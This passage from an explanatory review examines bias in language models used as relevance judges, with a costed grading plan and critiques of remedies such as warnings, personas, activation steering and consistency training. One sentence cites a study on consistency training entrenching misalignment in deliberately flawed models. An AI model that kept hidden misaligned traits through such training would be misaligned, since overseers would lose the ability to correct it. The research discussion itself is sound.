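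Human assessors also need protection from bias. In Eickhoff's study, crowd workers followed fake votes attributed to earlier workers, so an assessor should judge the passage before seeing the model's grade.

### A worked example

Suppose a research group has $500 to compare several search systems on 200 queries. It must grade 20,000 passages from 0 to 3, and counts a passage as relevant if its grade is at least 2. The instructions take 1,200 tokens, and each passage with its query takes 200. The group chooses Claude Sonnet 5.5, for which Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. A trained assessor costs $0.50 per passage, a figure invented for this example.

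| Procedure | Input cost |
|---|---|
| One passage per prompt, no caching | $56.00 |
| One passage per prompt, cached prefix | $10.40 |
| Batches of 25, cached prefix | $8.10 |
| Batches of 25 in nine orders, cached prefix | $72.86 |
| Fifteen sets of random batches of 25, cached prefix | $121.44 |

These costs leave out the model's output, which is cheap if the model writes only a grade. If it wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per passage, each run would cost another $40.

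The group should grade one passage per prompt, since batching would save only $2.30. This also prevents one system's good results from lowering the grades of its other results. The prompt should leave out publishers' names and earlier grades, and include dates only for queries that call for recent information.

The group can then repeat the grading with reworded instructions for another $10.40 and look for passages whose grades cross the line between 1 and 2. If rewording has about the same effect as it did on Xie and Alanwar's smaller models, roughly 600 to 1,700 passages will cross it. The remaining $479 pays for about 950 human labels.

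If the group used all of those labels on the disagreements, it could miss passages that both runs graded too generously. It could instead have assessors judge 300 passages chosen at random, which would reveal any general leniency, and use the other 650 labels on disagreements near the top of the systems' results, where nDCG gives passages the most weight. If the model is lenient, the group should adjust the model's cut-off before combining its labels with the assessors'. Otherwise, passages that only the model had graded would face a lower standard.

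The choice would be different if the group wanted the labels to train a ranker. A single run in batches of 20, each mixing strong and weak passages, would cost about $8, and Frohmann and colleagues' results suggest it could produce better training data than grading passages one at a time.

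## Reducing bias by instructions, personas and changes to the model

Developers can't always remove the cause of a bias from the prompt. A model that judges credibility, for example, may need the publisher's name. Developers can instead try to make the model less sensitive to that information, either by adding instructions, which can be used with any model, or by changing the model itself, which usually requires access to its internal workings.

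### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the distraction. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1, whose scores had dropped when the prompt contained a low score from an earlier round. They warned the model to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. Separately, they instructed it to analyse the text against each criterion before scoring. They tested both instructions on one summary, with 100 runs without a history and 400 with an earlier score.

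| Prompt | Mean score, no history | Mean score, with earlier score | Shift | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 17.7% |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 6.2% |

Neither instruction reduced the shift, and reasoning made it larger. The warning raised GPT-4.1's average score whether or not the prompt included an earlier score, so it made the scoring more generous without reducing the earlier score's influence. In prompts with an earlier score, the average rose from 3.817 to 4.043, back above the pass mark of 4, so a developer who looked only at those prompts would have thought the warning worked.

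Reasoning increased the effect of each extra point in the earlier score from 0.27 to 0.51, but the warning cut it to almost zero. GPT-4.1 still gave lower scores when the prompt contained a record of failure, but the severity of the failure no longer mattered.

The warning worked better on the marketing messages, where the history was a wrong label. On the 219 messages with an invented label, the label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points under the standard prompt and by 5.5 with reasoning. With the warning, accuracy was 74.43 per cent with or without the label, although the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −5.02 to 4.58 points. Seven of 163 correct answers still changed to the invented label, compared with 17 of 167 under the standard prompt.

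The scoring experiment detects any shift in scores, including general harshness towards a resubmitted text, and has no correct score for comparison. The message experiment measures only whether the model picks the right one of three categories, so it misses any influence too weak to change the category. If a warning stops a model from copying an earlier verdict but leaves it slightly harsher, the warning could therefore appear ineffective in the scoring experiment but effective in the message experiment.

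Even on the labels, the warning only partly worked. With it, GPT-4.1 corrected 66 of the older classifier's 222 real errors when it couldn't see the classifier's label and 50 when it could. Over all 441 messages, the wrong labels reduced the model's correct answers by 40 with the standard prompt, 44 with reasoning and 16 with the warning.

Kraishan tried nearly the opposite instruction, asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test problems, but only by 0.015 on average, compared with an average anchoring effect of 0.163. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

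### Naming the bias

A warning can also name a specific bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three newer models and seven biases. In the test for authority bias, the judge chose between a correct answer and a wrong one with added fake citations. The researchers either warned the judge about the bias beforehand or had it review its verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. The table shows accuracy on the authority test.

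| Model | Standard prompt | Warning | Review of own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.844 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.712 | 0.828 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.510 | 0.748 | 0.656 |

These gains are large, but across all seven biases the warning improved only 13 of the 21 results and made seven slightly worse, so Yin and colleagues overstate its improvements by calling them consistent. Reviewing the verdict improved 20 of the 21 results but required extra calls to the model.

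On the authority test, the warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 mistakes, while the review corrected 28. In a typical failure, Claude noted in its review that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in the verdict because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

The test has the same weakness as Kumar and Chopra's experiment with misleading sources, because every answer with an invented citation was wrong. A judge would have scored perfectly by rejecting anything with a citation, and the warning identified the feature to distrust.

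Developers also don't always know which bias to name. Asking Claude in the review only about "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on the authority test to just 0.808. For position bias, the general question worked about as well as the specific one.

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found that the effect of debiasing instructions depended on the type of bias. The instructions greatly reduced models' tendency to choose the first option in opinion questions, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent on decision problems involving anchoring and similar biases. They had almost no effect on order bias in choices between two options, which of these tasks is the closest to an LLM judge's work.

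### Personality prompts

Some psychologists have reported links between personality and bias, for example that people who are open to new ideas are less prone to anchoring and priming. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether giving a model a personality would reduce threshold priming. They used the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety). A language model wrote instructions for a high and a low version of each trait, making ten personas.

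They compared each persona with the default prompt on 49 queries, using three models and eight configurations (four batch sizes, each with two official grades for the test passages). For eight of the personas, the table shows in how many configurations the gap between scores after good passages and scores after poor ones was smaller than with the default prompt.

| Persona | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
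|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High neuroticism | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Low openness | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that certain personas, such as high openness and low neuroticism, consistently reduce priming. Low neuroticism beat the default in six of eight configurations on every model, but high openness did so in only two of eight on GPT-3.5. High agreeableness beat the default in every configuration on both Llama models but in none on GPT-3.5.

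Across all ten personas, the gap was smaller than the default in 136 of 240 comparisons (57 per cent), compared with about half if personas changed the gap at random. The results differed sharply by model, with the gap shrinking in 27 of 80 comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 60 of 80 for the smaller Llama model. On that Llama model, both the high and low versions of every trait reduced the gap in at least half of the configurations. This suggests that the extra text may have mattered more than the personality it described, or that the default gap happened to be unusually large. Testing an instruction of similar length that described no personality would have helped to separate these explanations.

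The counts also treat a tiny reduction in the gap the same as a large one. The paper doesn't report how accurate the labels were, which its authors acknowledge as a key limitation. Accuracy matters here because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming, but its labels would be useless.

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of personas that did measure agreement with human labels. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, graded passages one at a time. A persona with low agreeableness improved agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, for every model and collection. When GPT-4o-mini graded the TREC 2019 passages with step-by-step instructions, for example, this persona raised kappa from 0.246 to 0.283. Personas with high agreeableness or high openness rarely beat the default.

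This is nearly the reverse of the priming results for Llama 3 70B, where high agreeableness and high openness helped in every configuration and low agreeableness helped in only two. The comparison is indirect because the studies used different passages and only the 2025 study had them graded in batches. Still, a developer who chose a persona for its resistance to priming might get less accurate labels.

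The low-agreeableness persona may help simply by making the judge stricter, since LLM judges tend to overrate passages. Its instruction tells the model to "show skepticism" and point out flaws. If strictness is the cause, a developer might get much the same benefit without a persona by raising the cut-off for relevance.

The 2026 study also asked each model how confident it was in its grade, from 0 to 100. Low conscientiousness produced a better balance between overconfidence and underconfidence than the default in all 24 comparisons. The measure combines two quantities, with confidence expressed as a fraction:

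*A = 1 − mean confidence in wrong grades*

*B = mean confidence in right grades*

*balance = 2AB / (A + B)*

A judge that always reports 95 per cent confidence scores 0.095, while one that always reports 50 per cent scores 0.5, although both give all their grades the same confidence, whether right or wrong. A persona can therefore score well by lowering the model's confidence in every grade. This probably explains part of the result, since low conscientiousness also reduced confidence in correct grades.

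Finally, the researchers collected grades and confidence ratings from the ten personas and the default. They then trained a classifier on a tenth of the TREC 2021 passages to predict the human label from these 22 numbers. With GPT-4o-mini and step-by-step instructions, it reached a kappa of 0.371, compared with 0.343 for the best single persona. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from several hundred human labels, while the personas used none. It also takes 22 requests per passage.

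Against threshold priming, any persona has to compete with grading one passage per prompt, which removes the earlier passages altogether.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging several guesses from the same person can be more accurate than using one. Jhang tested a version of this on language models in November 2026. The model gave five estimates instead of one, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it was that an enthusiastic birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Its estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 per cent, and their weighted average was 1.925 per cent, almost the same as its single answer of 2 per cent.

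Besides having opposite effects on anchoring in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, the method had mixed results elsewhere. In one test, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should have been 100 per cent. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b's error rose by 10.68 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by 4.19. Jhang had registered 45 tests in advance, some of them on other questions. The increase in gpt-oss-120b's error was the only effect among them that was clearly large enough to matter by the study's own standard.

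A later experiment separated the effect of asking the model for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 points because the request changed the model's estimates. Once the model had given its estimates and weights, it made almost no difference whether Jhang used the weights or took a plain average.

The order of the answers may matter too. In a pilot with four probability problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.94 points when it gave a single answer and 19.32 when it gave five estimates in any order. The error was 7.34 when the model gave one estimate first and then listed five in ascending order. Four problems are too few to justify recommending a format, and none of these experiments tested relevance or credibility.

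### Changing a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can calculate how these differ on average between two contrasting sets of prompts. Activation steering subtracts a multiple of that difference while the model processes a new prompt, to weaken whatever distinguishes the two sets. In symbols,

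*h′ = h − αv*

where *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the average difference and *α* sets the strength.

For *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues calculated *v* from pairs of prompts, one encouraging the use of a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. Subtracting *v* reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers targeted anchoring and similar judgment biases, and 10.8 points when they targeted the effect of the order of options.

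The size of the gain is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model and type of bias, using 100 examples per type. Picking the best of so many combinations tends to exaggerate the gain unless it also appears on new examples.

In their control experiments, subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6 per cent better. A direction learned from one type of bias worked about as well on the others. Most of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the model's processing in general, which would also help explain why Qwen's abilities suffered.

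Mammen and colleagues used steering to reduce deference to experts. They had correct answers written in the style of an expert and in the style of a novice, without naming either, and calculated the average difference in the model's activations between the two. When a physician was said to have endorsed a wrong answer to a medical question, subtracting this difference from the middle layers brought accuracy back towards normal. The subtraction weakened the effect of the label "physician" even though no such labels were used to calculate the difference.

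But Mammen and colleagues show the recovery only in a chart and report no steering results for questions on which the physician was right. If steering removes trust in experts generally, models would also lose much of the accuracy they gained from correct endorsements.

### Training for consistent judgments

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whether or not an irrelevant feature is present. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four ways of doing this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The feature was a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before a multiple-choice question. One method trained the model to repeat the answer it gave without the suggestion. Two made its internal activity similar with and without the suggestion, and the fourth rewarded it for choosing the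 suggested answer no more often than it would have otherwise.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. However, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because the training had taught the models to ignore suggestions rather than tell good ones from bad. Gupta and colleagues point out that ignoring the suggestion is the easiest way to satisfy each of these training objectives. When they changed the training targets in one method to reflect whether the suggestion was right, the change mostly weakened the whole effect.

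The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the two methods based on internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training also carried over only weakly to other misleading cues, such as a planted earlier answer.

After training with the reward method, Gemma's apparent resistance to suggestions came partly from a tendency to answer D. It chose D on 54 per cent of questions that contained no suggestion, and a model that keeps answering D will seem to resist every suggestion of A, B or C.

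Training a model to be consistent can also preserve its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that such training was not neutral in any of the deliberately flawed models tested.

Some researchers train models specifically to judge. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a model designed to give the same verdict when two answers swap places, and to give consistent verdicts whether it grades answers singly or in pairs. A relevance judge needs similar consistency, but its verdicts still have to be checked against correct ones.

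Another approach is to train a separate model to detect bias in a judge's verdicts and prompt the judge to reconsider. Yin and colleagues tested such a detector, which other researchers had trained on four biases. On three biases outside its training, the detector made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases. It also made verdicts less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, although its training covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 0.837 to 0.604.

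### What a remedy has to show

A remedy should make the effect of the irrelevant feature smaller. Measuring this takes four conditions: the standard prompt and the remedy, each with and without the feature. If *s* is the average score, the remaining effect is

*s(remedy, feature present) − s(remedy, feature absent)*

and it should be closer to zero than the same difference under the standard prompt. Researchers should report its size and direction, since a remedy can also overcorrect. They also need a comparison with a neutral change, such as an unrelated instruction of the same length or a random steering direction.

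Reducing bias must not make the judge less accurate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures bias only on verdicts that were initially correct, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the measure. But a test also needs cases where the judge starts out wrong and the added information is right. Otherwise, a credibility judge that ignores every source would pass. For features that never carry information, such as the order of passages, agreement with human labels is enough.

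The improvement should then hold on models and tasks that were not used to choose the remedy. For threshold priming, researchers could choose an instruction or persona using one set of queries, then test it on new queries with a current model. They would report the remaining gap and the agreement with human labels, and compare both with the results of grading each passage in its own prompt.
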